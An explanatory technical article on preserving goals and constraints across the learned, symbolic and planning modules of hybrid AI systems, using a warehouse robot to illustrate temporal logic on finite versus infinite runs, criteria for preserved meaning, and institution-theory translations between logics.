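# Preserving goals and constraints across the learned, symbolic and search modules of hybrid AI systems

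## What passes between the modules of a hybrid AI system, and when has it kept its meaning?

A hybrid AI system combines components that learn from data with components that work on explicit symbols. The learned components are neural networks that recognise objects in images, read text or drive motors. The symbolic components are rule bases and logical theories. Many hybrid systems also contain a search procedure, such as a route planner, which generates candidate answers and compares them. Engineers build such systems because learned and symbolic components can each do things the other cannot. For example, a network can interpret a camera image, and a rule engine can return a proof with its conclusion.

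Each module of a hybrid AI system represents a goal or constraint (a *requirement*) in a different form. The rule base uses a formula, the planner uses a set of forbidden moves or a cost function, and the network uses training examples or a number to maximise. A person or program must restate the requirement for each module, and its meaning may change in the process. Logicians have general methods for translating between formal languages, chiefly institution theory, which describes whole logics and the mappings between them. How well these methods can preserve a requirement across a hybrid system depends on what passes between the modules and on what counts as the same meaning.

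*Modular Design Patterns for Hybrid Learning and Reasoning Systems* (van Bekkum, de Boer and colleagues, 2021) proposes diagrams, built from eight elementary patterns, for comparing hybrid systems that the literature describes in many vocabularies. Everything that flows through a diagram is either data (numbers, text, images, sensor streams) or symbols. A symbol designates something, combines with other symbols by fixed rules, and allows operations such as inference that yield new symbols. A photograph of a person is therefore data, and a name for the person is a symbol. Training turns data into a network, an expert writes a knowledge base by hand, and inference applies either one to a new case. A network that engineers train and then apply is ordinary machine learning, and a knowledge base applied to symbols is ordinary knowledge representation. The paper calls every other combination hybrid,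 including the Go program AlphaGo, in which a trained evaluation function feeds a symbolic search tree. Another example, from one of the paper's two case studies, is a robot that chooses its next action by reasoning over the output of trained networks, which detect and track objects on its camera, and an expert's description of the kinds of things its world contains.

In *Modular design patterns for neural-symbolic integration*, Mossakowski (2022) formalized these diagrams as graphs whose nodes have labels from a class hierarchy, and implemented them in Hets, a tool for specifications written in several logics. Hets can check that a diagram is well formed and that a detailed diagram refines a rougher one. It can also combine diagrams by merging their shared nodes. This fails, for instance, if it would merge a hand-made knowledge base with a statistical network and the hierarchy has no class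 covering both. But the label "symbol" doesn't specify which symbols pass through a node or what they stand for. Mossakowski lists adding this information as future work. Symbols would need a *signature*, a list of the names a language may use, and data would need dimensions. Without them, a diagram can show that a rule base feeds a planner, but not whether "occupied" means the same thing in both.

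A requirement can change form many times in a single system. *EvoPlan* (Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that takes its task in ordinary language. The system translates the task into PDDL, a standard language for planning problems in which each action has preconditions and effects. A language model proposes and repairs a plan, and a conventional program, the validator VAL, checks that every action is possible when its turn comes and that the plan reaches the goal. Navigation software expands each action into waypoints, and a last check compares the waypoints with a constraint in signal temporal logic, a logic about measured quantities over time. An evolutionary search extracted that constraint from recordings of earlier drives. One clause, found in recordings of robots that people steered along pavements, requires clearance to be at least 0.48 metres at all times.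 The whole loop ran in simulation and on a Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot.

In some test tasks, the goal and the actions used different vocabularies. For example, the goal might require something to be *heated* when the available action was *toast*. Fast Downward, a classical planner that matches or beats EvoPlan when the vocabularies agree, solved 44% of the mismatched household tasks and none of the mismatched block-stacking tasks. EvoPlan solved 98–100%, using a single call to the language model to produce a dictionary for rewriting the goal. Because the goal is rewritten before validation, VAL checks the plan against the rewritten goal. If the dictionary were wrong, a plan could pass validation without achieving the original goal.

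### A warehouse robot and its two requirements

One requirement is easier to follow from module to module in a simpler robot that moves shelves in a warehouse whose floor is a grid of cells. A camera network estimates the probability that each cell is occupied. A rule base receives these estimates and holds the operating rules. A route planner searches for a sequence of cells from the robot's position to its destination, and a learned motor policy turns the next cell on the route into wheel commands.

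A probability from the camera network has to become a fact in the rule base. If the network gives cell 14 a 0.7 probability of being occupied, should the rules treat it as occupied? *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, separates the model's report from the fact. The model's answer enters the rule base as a dated record, with any confidence stored as a number, and a separate rule decides, on evidence it can check, whether the record becomes a fact. The robot architecture in *Embodied Neuro-symbolic AI* (2026) keeps the uncertainty for longer, in a symbolic "belief state" between perception and planning, but the planner still has to route the robot through cell 14 or around it.

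The robot has two requirements: never enter an occupied cell, and return to the charger again and again. To state them exactly takes four notions from logic. The signature here has three symbols:

- *enter*: the robot is moving into the cell ahead of it
- *occupied*: something already stands in that cell
- *charge*: the robot is on the charger

A *sentence* is a formula that uses these symbols and the connectives of the logic. A *model*, in the logician's sense rather than the sense of a trained network, is a situation in which each sentence is true or false. A model *satisfies* a sentence that is true in it. For the robot, a model is a *run*, a sequence of steps numbered from 0, with a record at each step of which of the three symbols are true.

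The *labelling function* maps physical situations to those records. In *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime*, Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues (2026) use logical formulas to steer a learned robot policy. They assume the labelling function is known and note that simulators and perception systems can supply it. They train one network to propose short movements and another to predict which symbols will become true after each movement. Neither network receives the formula during training. At run time, an automaton, a finite-state device that tracks progress through the formula, ranks the proposed movements by their predicted labels. Apart from an optional safety refinement, the formula affects the robot's movements only through these labels.

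The instructions in that system, like the warehouse robot's requirements, are formulas of *linear temporal logic* (LTL). To "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) it adds operators about time. The robot needs two of them:

- □φ, "always φ", is true at step *i* if φ is true at step *i* and at every later step.
- ◇φ, "eventually φ", is true at step *i* if φ is true at step *i* or at some later step.

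A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The requirements become:

□¬(enter ∧ occupied)

□◇charge

The second formula reads from the outside in: at every step, there is a charging step now or still to come.

### The same formula on finite and infinite runs

LTL began as a logic of infinite runs, which suits a robot meant to work indefinitely. If the robot charges at steps 3, 6, 9 and so on, another charging step always lies ahead, so ◇charge is true at every step and □◇charge is true at step 0. If it charges at steps 3 and 6 and never again, ◇charge is false from step 7 onward, so □◇charge is false at step 0. The same is true for any finite number of charging steps, so □◇charge requires infinitely many.

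A route planner, however, produces finite plans. The usual way to apply LTL to them keeps LTL's formulas and definitions, but "every later step" extends only to the plan's last step. Plans P and Q each have five steps. P charges only at the last step, and Q charges at every step except the last.

| Step | P charges | ◇charge in P | Q charges | ◇charge in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | true | yes | true |
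| 1 | no | true | yes | true |
| 2 | no | true | yes | true |
| 3 | no | true | yes | true |
| 4 (last) | yes | true | no | false |

P satisfies □◇charge and Q violates it. At the last step "now or later" can only mean now, so whether a run satisfies the formula depends only on whether charge is true at that step. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) states the general result that on finite runs □◇φ is equivalent to φ being true at the last step. The planner has received the rule base's formula character for character, but the formula now means "finish on the charger".

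The other requirement, □¬(enter ∧ occupied), keeps its meaning when copied the same way. An infinite run satisfies it exactly when every finite beginning of that run does, because any violation happens at a particular step.

*Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, 2014) quotes planning papers that mistakenly proposed using automata designed for infinite runs on finite ones, with the accepting states as final states. A small counterexample, adapted to a warehouse robot, shows the problem. It has four constraints: the robot visits the east dock at some point, every east dock visit is followed by a later west dock visit, every west dock visit is followed by a later east dock visit, and the robot is never at both docks at once. An infinite run can satisfy all four by shuttling between the docks forever. No finite run can, because the last dock visit would need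 another one after it.

De Giacomo and colleagues also give a test for when the confusion is harmless. They extend a finite run with endless "end" steps at which every other symbol is false. A formula is "insensitive to infiniteness" if it always has the same truth value on the finite run and on its extension, and an ordinary LTL reasoner can check this. All but one of the standard patterns in DECLARE, a language for describing business processes, pass the test, which may help explain why so few people noticed the problem. The robot's first requirement also passes, because nothing can violate it once *enter* and *occupied* are false forever. The requirement □◇charge fails, because a plan that finishes on the charger satisfies it, but the extended run, in which *charge* is false after the plan ends, does not.

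The answer depends on how the finite plan is extended to an infinite run. *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (Bauer and Haslum, 2010) studies the common practice of repeating the last state forever. If a plan ends with the robot on the charger, the robot stays there for the rest of the infinite run. □◇charge is then true of both the plan and the infinite run, but the infinite run describes a robot that never returns to work.

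Finite-run methods can preserve the requirement to keep returning to the charger forever. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (Weinhuber, Prokop and colleagues, 2026) translates LTL into a logic called LTLf+, which pairs each finite-run formula with a statement of how many beginnings of an infinite run must satisfy it: at least one, all, infinitely many, or all but finitely many. For the charger, the formula can be "the last step is a charging step" and the statement "infinitely many". A run has infinitely many beginnings that end on the charger exactly when it visits the charger infinitely often, so the translation preserves the requirement. The main drawback is that the original formula must first be put into a normal form, which can be exponentially longer. The translation itself then takes linear time.

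So whether two formulas look alike does not determine whether they mean the same thing. De Giacomo and Vardi translate finite-run LTL into first-order logic, the logic of "for all" and "there exists", by treating the steps as numbers. The first requirement becomes, in effect, ∀x ¬(enter(x) ∧ occupied(x)), meaning that there is no step x at which the robot enters an occupied cell. They prove that a formula is true at step *i* of a run exactly when its translation is true of the number *i* in the matching first-order structure. They translate the runs as well as the formulas, and institution theory generalises this arrangement to other logics.

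Besides the length of runs, a formula also leaves unstated whether truth comes in degrees. *Defining Neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) treats a system's semantics as separate from its language, and gives the example "happiness requires a coffee or a publication". Under ordinary two-valued logic, a happy person must have at least one of the two. Under one common fuzzy logic, where truth runs from 0 to 1, having each to degree 0.5 makes the sentence fully true.

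Missing information matters at least as much for the robot. If the camera over cell 14 breaks and no report arrives, a rule base that treats whatever it cannot derive as false concludes that the cell is free, while one that separates "false" from "unknown" does not. In FrameX, the rule engine behind the catalogue by Handschuh and colleagues, programmers declare which convention applies, and the engine keeps a failed call distinct from a logical unknown. If an engineer copies the rule "enter only if not occupied" from a rule base that recognizes "unknown" into one that treats it as false, the rule's text is unchanged, but the robot may now drive into unmonitored cells.

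### Six things that "keeping its meaning" can require

People may mean different things when they ask whether a requirement has kept its meaning. The definitions below compare an old version of a requirement with a new one. A *policy* is a rule for choosing the next action in every situation.

| Criterion | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Same permitted behaviours | A run satisfies the new version exactly when the matching run satisfies the old one |
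| Same logical consequences | A sentence in the old vocabulary follows from the old version exactly when its translation follows from the new one |
| One-way safety | Every run that satisfies the new version also satisfies the old one |
| Same best policies | The policies that do best by the new version are the ones that do best by the old one |
| Near-best stays near-best | A policy that falls slightly short by the new version falls only slightly short by the old one |
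| Same things denoted | Each symbol is true of the same physical situations on both sides |

The finite-run copy of □◇charge preserves neither the behaviours the original permits, as plan Q shows, nor the conclusions that follow from it. De Giacomo and Vardi note that "always eventually" and "eventually always" are equivalent on finite runs, since both require only that the condition hold at the last step. The planner could therefore infer "from some point on, the robot stays on the charger" from "the robot always returns to the charger eventually". This inference is wrong on infinite runs, where a robot that charges once an hour and leaves again satisfies the premise but violates the conclusion. These differences arise even though *charge* means being on the charger in both modules.

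A requirement can have the same consequences in the vocabulary two modules share and still permit different behaviours in each. Say the planner has a symbol that the rule base lacks, *reserved*, for a cell that another robot has booked. The planner's version of the first requirement also forbids entering reserved cells. Any sentence about entering, occupation and charging that follows from the planner's version already followed from the rule base's version. To see why, take any run that satisfies the rule base's version, and suppose that no cell in it is ever reserved. The run then also satisfies the planner's version and everything that follows from it. A comparison of consequences in the shared vocabulary would therefore find no difference, even though the planner rejects routes that the rule base allows.

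That change is harmless in one respect, because the planner's version is one-way safe. For many constraints, this is enough. When both versions are formulas in the same logic, one-way safety is just logical implication. Software can decide this, though the problem is PSPACE-complete for LTL on both finite and infinite runs and can be slow for large formulas. One-way safety is also easy to achieve by forbidding too much. Suppose the new version forbids the robot from entering an occupied cell or any cell next to one, and every approach to the charger runs beside a permanent pillar. The new version is one-way safe, but the robot can never reach the charger. Even a version that no run satisfies is one-way safe for every constraint.

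For a learned module the new version is often a score rather than a formula, and a score permits and forbids nothing. What counts then is which policy comes out on top. Imagine that the robot has two policies to choose from. Policy A returns to the charger every 100 steps forever. Policy B does the same ten times and then parks in a corner for good. Judged by □◇charge, A certainly succeeds and B certainly fails. Now replace the formula with a score that gives one point for each return, multiplied by 0.99 for every step that has gone by. A is still the best policy, so that criterion holds. But B earns about 99.996% of A's score, because returns in the distant future count for almost nothing. A training procedure that stops within a hundredth of a percent of the best score could stop at B, which in the end fails the requirement completely. (Turning logical goals into rewards has a theory of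 its own, and this kind of gap is one of its main concerns.)

All five of these criteria can hold while the symbols stand for the wrong things. Suppose everyone in the training images wore an orange vest, and the camera network learned to report orange patches as occupied. The formula is intact in the rule base, the planner draws every correct inference, and each recorded run satisfies □¬(enter ∧ occupied), but the network can miss a visitor in a grey coat. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) lists ensuring that a network and a human-written specification attach compatible meanings to their symbols as one of the field's two major challenges. Satisfying the rules does not ensure this. Researchers call one well-studied form of this failure a "reasoning shortcut". Comparing formulas cannot detect it, since the formulas are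 identical.

### Whether the first version was right

All six criteria compare a new version with an old one, so none of them shows whether the old one was any good. The robot's requirements, as written above, have faults that a perfect translation would preserve in every module. *Enter* is true only while the robot moves into a new cell, so if a person steps into the cell where the robot is standing, the robot can turn on the spot and strike them without violating □¬(enter ∧ occupied). The requirement □◇charge sets no limit on the time between visits to the charger, so a run in which the robot returns after one day, then two, then four, and so on satisfies it, regardless of how long the battery lasts. A robot that never leaves the charger also satisfies both requirements.

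Marra and colleagues likewise note that a system can provably satisfy a formal specification without doing what the user wanted, if the specification doesn't capture it faithfully. EvoPlan treats this gap as part of the problem. An instruction such as "drive to the cafeteria" doesn't mention stopping at red lights or keeping a distance from pedestrians, and Nukapotula and colleagues assume that nobody has written those norms down. Their method learns a constraint that approximates the norms from recorded drives, assuming that every recorded drive was acceptable, and they define safety relative to that constraint. If the recorded drivers habitually drove too close to people, the constraint would allow the robot to do so too, and the robot could still pass every later check.

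## How does institution theory translate a requirement from one logic into another?

Suppose the rule base states a requirement correctly, and the requirement must now be restated for the planner. Comparing the two formulas cannot show whether they mean the same thing, because the rule base and the planner may interpret the same formula over different runs. Institution theory therefore defines a translation as a mapping of both sentences and models, with a single condition linking the two mappings.

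Joseph Goguen and Rod Burstall began the theory in the late 1970s while working on Clear, a language for building large program specifications out of small ones. Their *Institutions* (1992) describes a "population explosion" among the logics used in computer science, and adds that each theorem prover tends to have its own logic. Yet many of the results people needed, such as how to join two specifications that share a part, did not depend on the choice of logic. In *A Study in the Foundations of Programming Methodology*, Goguen and Burstall give three aims for the theory: to do as much computer science as possible without choosing a logic, to transfer results and theorem provers from one logic to another, and to combine several logics. The name was half a joke about the supporters of rival specification languages, who, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*,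 had by then built social institutions around those languages, with their own conferences and user groups.

### Four parts and a condition

An *institution* describes a logic by four things:

- a collection of signatures, with the *signature morphisms* between them, which are the permitted ways of replacing one vocabulary by another
- for each signature, a set of sentences
- for each signature, a collection of models
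- for each signature, a satisfaction relation between models and sentences

A signature morphism φ from Σ to Σ′ may rename symbols, add new ones, or map two symbols to the same one. It acts on sentences and models in opposite directions. It turns each Σ-sentence ρ into a Σ′-sentence φ(ρ), usually by replacing its symbols. It turns each Σ′-model M′ into a Σ-model, called the *reduct* of M′ and written M′|φ.

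The robot example shows why models have to be translated in the opposite direction from sentences. If the planner has the symbol *reserved* and the rule base lacks it, a program can turn any planner record into a rule-base record by deleting the entry for *reserved*. To turn a rule-base record into a planner record, the program would have to invent that entry.

The *satisfaction condition* must hold for every signature morphism φ, sentence ρ and model M′. With ⊨ for "satisfies", it is:

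M′|φ ⊨ ρ if and only if M′ ⊨ φ(ρ)

Goguen and Burstall's slogan for institution theory is "Truth is invariant under change of notation." Their full definition uses category theory, the mathematics of structures and the mappings between them. It mostly adds the routine requirement that applying two signature morphisms in turn has the same effect on sentences and models as applying their combination.

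Propositional logic is the simplest example. A signature is a set of symbols, and a model is a *valuation*, which makes each symbol true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a morphism that sends two symbols to one. In the warehouse, the rule base might distinguish *occupied* from *reserved* while the planner has only *blocked*, so φ sends both symbols to *blocked*. The reduct of a planner model then gives *occupied* and *reserved* whatever value *blocked* has. The sentence "reserved ∧ ¬occupied", which describes a cell that another robot has booked but not yet reached, translates to "blocked ∧ ¬blocked".

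| Planner's model | Its reduct | reserved ∧ ¬occupied, in the reduct | blocked ∧ ¬blocked, in the planner's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| blocked is true | occupied and reserved are both true | false | false |
| blocked is false | occupied and reserved are both false | false | false |

The two sides agree in every row, so the satisfaction condition holds for this sentence. But the translation loses the distinction between reserved and occupied cells. In the rule base, "reserved ∧ ¬occupied" is true of some cells, but its translation, "blocked ∧ ¬blocked", can never be true in the planner. Likewise, "reserved → occupied" is false of some cells in the rule base, but its translation, "blocked → blocked", is true of every cell. The satisfaction condition permits this because it concerns only rule-base models that are reducts of planner models, and no such reduct contains a cell that is reserved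 but unoccupied. Goguen and Burstall point out that, in general, a sentence may follow from others after translation even if it did not follow from them before.

LTL is an institution too. Its models are runs, and in the reduct of a run along φ, a symbol p is true at a step exactly when φ(p) is true at that step of the original run. The satisfaction condition therefore holds for single symbols by definition. It also holds for longer formulas because each operator's truth depends only on the truth of its parts at various steps. In logics with quantifiers, the corresponding proof can be difficult.

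### Moving to another logic

A signature morphism changes the vocabulary within one logic. To move a requirement into a different logic takes an institution *comorphism*, which consists of three maps:

- Φ sends each signature Σ of the source logic to a signature Φ(Σ) of the target logic.
- α sends each Σ-sentence to a Φ(Σ)-sentence.
- β sends each Φ(Σ)-model back to a Σ-model.

For every source sentence ρ and every target model M′, the maps must satisfy:

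M′ ⊨ α(ρ) if and only if β(M′) ⊨ ρ

The translations must also be compatible with changes of vocabulary, so that renaming symbols and then translating gives the same result as translating and then renaming. The satisfaction condition defines precisely what it means for a requirement and its translation to permit the same behaviours, with β determining which source run matches each target run.

Goguen and Burstall's original notion, the *institution morphism*, maps signatures and models in one direction and sentences in the other. Informally, according to Mossakowski and Tarlecki's *Heterogeneous Logical Environments for Distributed Specifications*, a morphism projects a richer logic onto a poorer one, while a comorphism represents a simpler logic inside a more complex one. For example, a morphism from LTL to propositional logic can leave the signature unchanged, keep only step 0 of each run,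 and read each propositional sentence as an LTL formula. The satisfaction condition holds because a formula without temporal operators is true of a run exactly when it is true at step 0. Because the signature does not change, the same maps also form a comorphism from propositional logic to LTL.

The choice between a morphism and a comorphism matters more when signatures change. Goguen and Roşu (2002), in *Institution Morphisms*, argue that morphisms are often simpler, because forgetting structure takes fewer arbitrary decisions than adding it. They grant that some people may prefer comorphisms when reusing a theorem prover, because a comorphism translates signatures and sentences in the same direction. The choice makes little difference in principle, since Mossakowski and Tarlecki show how to replace any morphism with two comorphisms that share an intermediate institution, and vice versa.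 But a comorphism is more convenient for translating a requirement from one module's vocabulary into another's.

### A worked case: modal logic in first-order logic

Modal logic extends propositional logic with an operator that is also written □ but has a more general meaning than in LTL. A model, called a Kripke model, has a set of worlds, a relation stating which worlds are accessible from which, and a record of the symbols true at each world. □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world accessible from it. The model satisfies a sentence if the sentence is true at all its worlds. For the robot, let the worlds be cells, and let one cell be accessible from another if the robot can get there in one move. The sentence

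charge → □¬occupied

then means that no cell one move from the charger is occupied.

Mossakowski, Diaconescu and Tarlecki (2009), in *What is a Logic Translation?*, present the standard translation of modal logic into first-order logic as a comorphism. Φ turns each symbol into a predicate with one argument, and adds a predicate R with two arguments for accessibility. α replaces "charge" by "charge(x)", replaces □ by "for all y such that R(x, y)", and puts "for all x" in front of the whole sentence. The example becomes:

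∀x (charge(x) → ∀y (R(x, y) → ¬occupied(y)))

β takes a first-order structure and reads its elements as worlds, R as accessibility, and each predicate as the set of worlds where the symbol is true.

For example, a robot can move between neighbouring cells in a row of three, *a*, *b* and *c*, with the charger in *a* and a pallet in *c*. In the first-order structure, only *a* satisfies charge(x), and the only y with R(a, y) is *b*, which is unoccupied, so the translated sentence is true. In the Kripke model, □¬occupied is true at *a* for the same reason, and the other two cells satisfy the original sentence because the charger isn't there. If a visitor steps into *b*, both versions become false. The agreement holds in general because each clause of α restates the corresponding clause in the definition of modal truth.

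Because of the quantifier in front, α does not turn negations into negations. The translation of "¬occupied" means that no cell is occupied, whereas the negation of the translation of "occupied" means only that some cell is unoccupied. Some logicians require a translation to preserve the grammar of sentences in this sense, but Mossakowski and colleagues do not, because the requirement would rule out this standard example.

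### Carrying consequences over and back

A sentence ρ follows from a set of sentences Γ if every model that satisfies all of Γ also satisfies ρ. Every comorphism preserves this relation. To see why, suppose ρ follows from Γ in the source logic, and let M′ be any target model that satisfies the translated premises α(Γ). Then β(M′) satisfies Γ by the comorphism's condition, so it also satisfies ρ. The same condition then implies that M′ satisfies α(ρ). Therefore α(ρ) follows from α(Γ).

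The argument for the reverse direction also needs every source model that satisfies Γ to correspond to some target model. Suppose α(ρ) follows from α(Γ), and let M be any source model that satisfies Γ. If some target model M′ has β(M′) = M, then M′ satisfies α(Γ), hence also α(ρ), and so M satisfies ρ. If no such M′ exists, the argument does not apply to M, and α(ρ) may follow from α(Γ) only because no target model corresponds to M.

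A comorphism is a *conservative translation* if every source model is β(M′) for some target model M′. Under a conservative translation, a sentence follows from others exactly when its translation follows from theirs. (Mossakowski and colleagues call this property of β "model-expansive" and use "conservative" for any translation that preserves consequences in both directions.) The modal translation is conservative because any Kripke model can be written as a first-order structure.

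The planner's copy of □◇charge comes from a comorphism that isn't conservative. Let the source be LTL on infinite runs and the target be LTL on finite runs, with □ and ◇ as the only temporal operators in both. Φ and α change nothing, and β extends a finite plan by repeating its last step forever, following the planning practice that Bauer and Haslum studied. The condition holds for every formula. Once the last step begins to repeat, nothing changes any more, so "always" and "eventually" both reduce to what is true at that step, just as they do at the end of a finite plan. (With an operator for "at the next step", this would fail, since the last step of a plan has no next step.)

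However, every infinite run that β produces eventually stands still, so no finite plan corresponds to a robot that keeps leaving the charger and coming back. The planner can therefore falsely infer that the robot eventually stays on the charger, and the comorphism's condition does not prevent this.

Conservativity is sufficient for consequences to carry back to the source logic, but not necessary. Suppose the target logic had only the infinite runs that end in a repeating cycle. If β mapped each of these runs to itself, most infinite runs in the source logic would have no counterpart in the target, so conservativity would fail. But any satisfiable LTL formula is true of some run that ends in a repeating cycle, so finite sets of premises would still have the same consequences in both logics.

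Some computer scientists have argued that the satisfaction condition is too strong and that half of it is enough: whenever M′ satisfies the translated sentence, its reduct should satisfy the original. For a constraint, this half is one-way safety. But the proof that consequences carry over uses the other half in its last step, and according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost none of the theory's general results hold without the full equivalence. Goguen also replied that the critics' counterexamples came from badly chosen signature morphisms, and that a better choice restores the condition. A planner that forbids too much can therefore be safe without being a translation in this sense, but an engineer would have to prove its safety separately.

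### Adding axioms, and borrowing a prover

Sometimes the target logic has models that correspond to nothing in the source. A *theoroidal comorphism* therefore maps each source signature to a target signature and a set of axioms. The comorphism's condition then has to hold only for target models that satisfy those axioms.

Goguen and Roşu discuss the case of equality. Suppose the rule base contains "dock3 = cell14", two names for one place, and an engineer wants to use a theorem prover with no built-in equality. Φ adds an ordinary two-place predicate *eq*, and α replaces "=" with *eq*. Without axioms, the target logic allows a structure in which eq(dock3, cell14) is true but cell14 is occupied and dock3 is free, which is impossible in any model of the rule base. So Φ also adds axioms saying that everything is *eq* to itself, that *eq* works in both directions and can be chained, and that things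 related by *eq* have the same properties. A structure that satisfies these axioms may still contain distinct elements related by *eq*, so β merges them. It can do this because the axioms guarantee that the merged elements agree on everything else.

Axioms cannot always exclude the unwanted models. For example, a translation of finite-run LTL into ordinary first-order logic cannot use axioms to restrict the models to finite sequences, because any set of first-order axioms that allows arbitrarily long finite sequences also allows an infinite structure. De Giacomo and Vardi avoid the problem by interpreting their first-order sentences over finite sequences. Codescu (2009), in *Generalized Theoroidal Institution Comorphisms*, extended the definition of theoroidal comorphisms because of translations that arose in implementing Hets, the tool for specifications in several logics.

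A main use of comorphisms is *borrowing* a prover from another logic. Suppose an engineer needs to know whether ρ follows from the operating rules Γ, in a logic that is pleasant to write in but has no good prover. The engineer can translate both along a comorphism and give α(Γ) and α(ρ) to a prover for the target logic. If the prover finds a proof and is sound, α(ρ) follows from α(Γ). If the comorphism is also conservative, ρ follows from Γ. The 1992 paper already contained a theorem of this kind, for institution morphisms whose model map reaches every model.

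Without conservativity, a borrowed prover's positive answers are unreliable. For example, a tool for finite runs would confirm the false inference about the charger. Its negative answers are still valid, because β turns any plan that satisfies α(Γ) but not α(ρ) into an infinite run that satisfies Γ but not ρ. So an engineer can safely use a finite-run tool to search for counterexamples to claims about infinite runs, as long as the formulas use only □ and ◇.

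### How much the definitions let through

Critics of institution theory object that its definition is too abstract to single out real logics. For example, an institution can have photographs as its sentences and the days of the week as its models, with a day "satisfying" the photographs that people took on it. If there is only one signature, and its only morphism leaves everything unchanged, the satisfaction condition holds trivially.

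Defenders of the theory reply that the definition is a template, and that the established logics all fit it. A theorem that requires more specific properties, such as a conjunction for every two sentences or a complete proof system, includes them as extra hypotheses. It then applies to every logic with those properties, including logics invented later. Goguen and Roşu suspect that mathematicians took little interest in the theory because they tend to believe in one true logic, whereas computer scientists had practical reasons to use several and wrote hundreds of papers on institutions.

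The reply defends the theorems well. The proof about consequences above, for instance, needs only the comorphism's condition, and excluding photographs from the definition would not improve the proof. But the definition of a comorphism is just as permissive, which raises a different concern for an engineer who wants to know whether a requirement has kept its meaning.

Two maps, α and β, form a comorphism from propositional logic to any logic that has a sentence "true", which every model satisfies, and a sentence "false", which none does. β sends every target model to the valuation that makes all symbols true. α sends a sentence to "true" if that valuation satisfies it and to "false" otherwise. The satisfaction condition holds because M′ satisfies α(ρ) exactly when α(ρ) is "true", which is exactly when the all-true valuation, β(M′), satisfies ρ. The maps are also compatible with renaming symbols,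 since an all-true valuation stays all-true under any change of vocabulary.

This translation turns the constraint ¬(*enter* ∧ *occupied*) into "false", which no plan can satisfy. If β uses the all-false valuation instead, and α changes to match, the constraint becomes "true" and the planner may drive anywhere. Conservativity excludes both of these useless translations, because β reaches only one valuation and a source with at least one symbol has at least two. As a result, the translations also introduce consequences that don't hold in the source. In the all-true version, *occupied* and *enter* both translate to "true", so their translations follow from each other, although neither symbol follows from the other in the source.

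Conservativity is still a weak test of meaning if it requires only that consequences agree. Jeřábek (2012), in *The ubiquity of conservative translations*, proved that such a translation into classical propositional logic exists for every logic with countably many formulas in which each consequence needs only finitely many premises. The construction takes the formulas in a fixed order and gives each one a fresh symbol, then adjusts the result so that it is true wherever the earlier formulas force it to be true and false wherever they force it to be false. Formulas can grow doubly exponentially in length, but if a program can decide what follows from what in the original logic, a program can also compute the translation. Jeřábek shows that most non-classical logics can also serve as the target, so almost any two reasonable logics translate into each other. Exceptions include the "logic of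 paradox", which allows sentences to be both true and false. Classical logic has no conservative translation into it.

Mossakowski and colleagues describe an even cruder translation into rules of the form "if p₁ and … and pₙ, then p". Each sentence of the source logic becomes a single symbol, and each entailment between those sentences becomes an axiom. For example, ¬(enter ∧ occupied) might become *p417*. A prover for the target logic could still determine everything that follows from the constraint, but a planner could not use *p417* to reject a move, because nothing in the symbol refers to a cell or a movement. They leave open how to define a "structural" translation in a way that excludes such cases.

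### Swapping "occupied" and "free"

Another translation preserves the structure of every sentence and covers every model, but can still make the robot run into a visitor. Let the signature be *enter*, *occupied* and *free*, and let the translation swap *occupied* and *free* in every sentence and swap their truth values in every model. This is a signature morphism from the signature to itself, so the satisfaction condition covers it. It is also conservative, because each model is the reduct of its own swapped version. The swap turns the rule base's □¬(enter ∧ occupied) into □¬(enter ∧ free) for the planner.

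Suppose the robot drives into a cell where a visitor is standing and hits the visitor. In the planner's record, *enter* and *occupied* are true and *free* is false, so the step satisfies the translated constraint. In the reduct of that record, *enter* and *free* are true and *occupied* is false, so the step also satisfies the original constraint. The two results agree, as the theory guarantees, despite the collision.

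The same translation would be correct if a wiring fault had swapped the two signals on their way to the planner. The planner's *free* would then be true of occupied cells, so the swapped constraint would keep the robot out of them. Sentences, models and consequences are the same in both cases, so the definition of a comorphism does not distinguish between them.

What differs is how each module labels the world. Let *s* be a physical course of events in the warehouse, let P(s) be the planner's record of it, and let R(s) be the rule base's record. The model map fits the warehouse if, for every *s* that can occur:

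β(P(s)) = R(s)

When this equation holds, the comorphism's condition ensures, as the engineer wanted, that the planner's record of *s* satisfies the translated requirement exactly when the rule base's record of *s* satisfies the original. The swap satisfies the equation when the wires are crossed but violates it when they work, because β then turns "occupied" into "free" while the rule base correctly records "occupied".

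Physical events are not part of an institution, so the theory guarantees only that truth carries over relative to β, and someone has to supply a β that fits the warehouse. When a camera network produces the records, the equation has to be checked empirically, by comparing the network's reports with what happens on the warehouse floor.

Even between two logics, the choice of models can determine whether a suitable β exists. In 1925 Andrei Kolmogorov translated classical logic into intuitionistic logic, where φ does not follow from ¬¬φ, by inserting double negations throughout each sentence. Richard Epstein later argued that no translation from classical to intuitionistic logic could be faithful to the standard models of both, and asked whether other models would help. Mossakowski and colleagues showed that they do. They kept Kolmogorov's α and let the models of both logics have more than two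 truth values. β then replaces each symbol's intuitionistic value *a* with ¬¬*a*, and the resulting values obey the classical laws.

For the charger requirement, β was the map that repeats a plan's last step forever. It fits a robot that parks when its plan runs out. If the robot instead receives a new plan and drives off, the rule base records an infinite run that differs from the one β supplies, so a plan that satisfies □◇charge does not guarantee that the robot will ever charge again.

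## How can requirements written in several logics be held together?

A comorphism connects two logics, but a hybrid system may use more than two. For the warehouse robot, one engineer might write the operating rules in LTL while another describes the building in an *ontology*, a formal account of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Each document can be consistent on its own even if no robot could follow the rules in the building described. To find such a conflict, someone has to define when both documents are true of the same warehouse.

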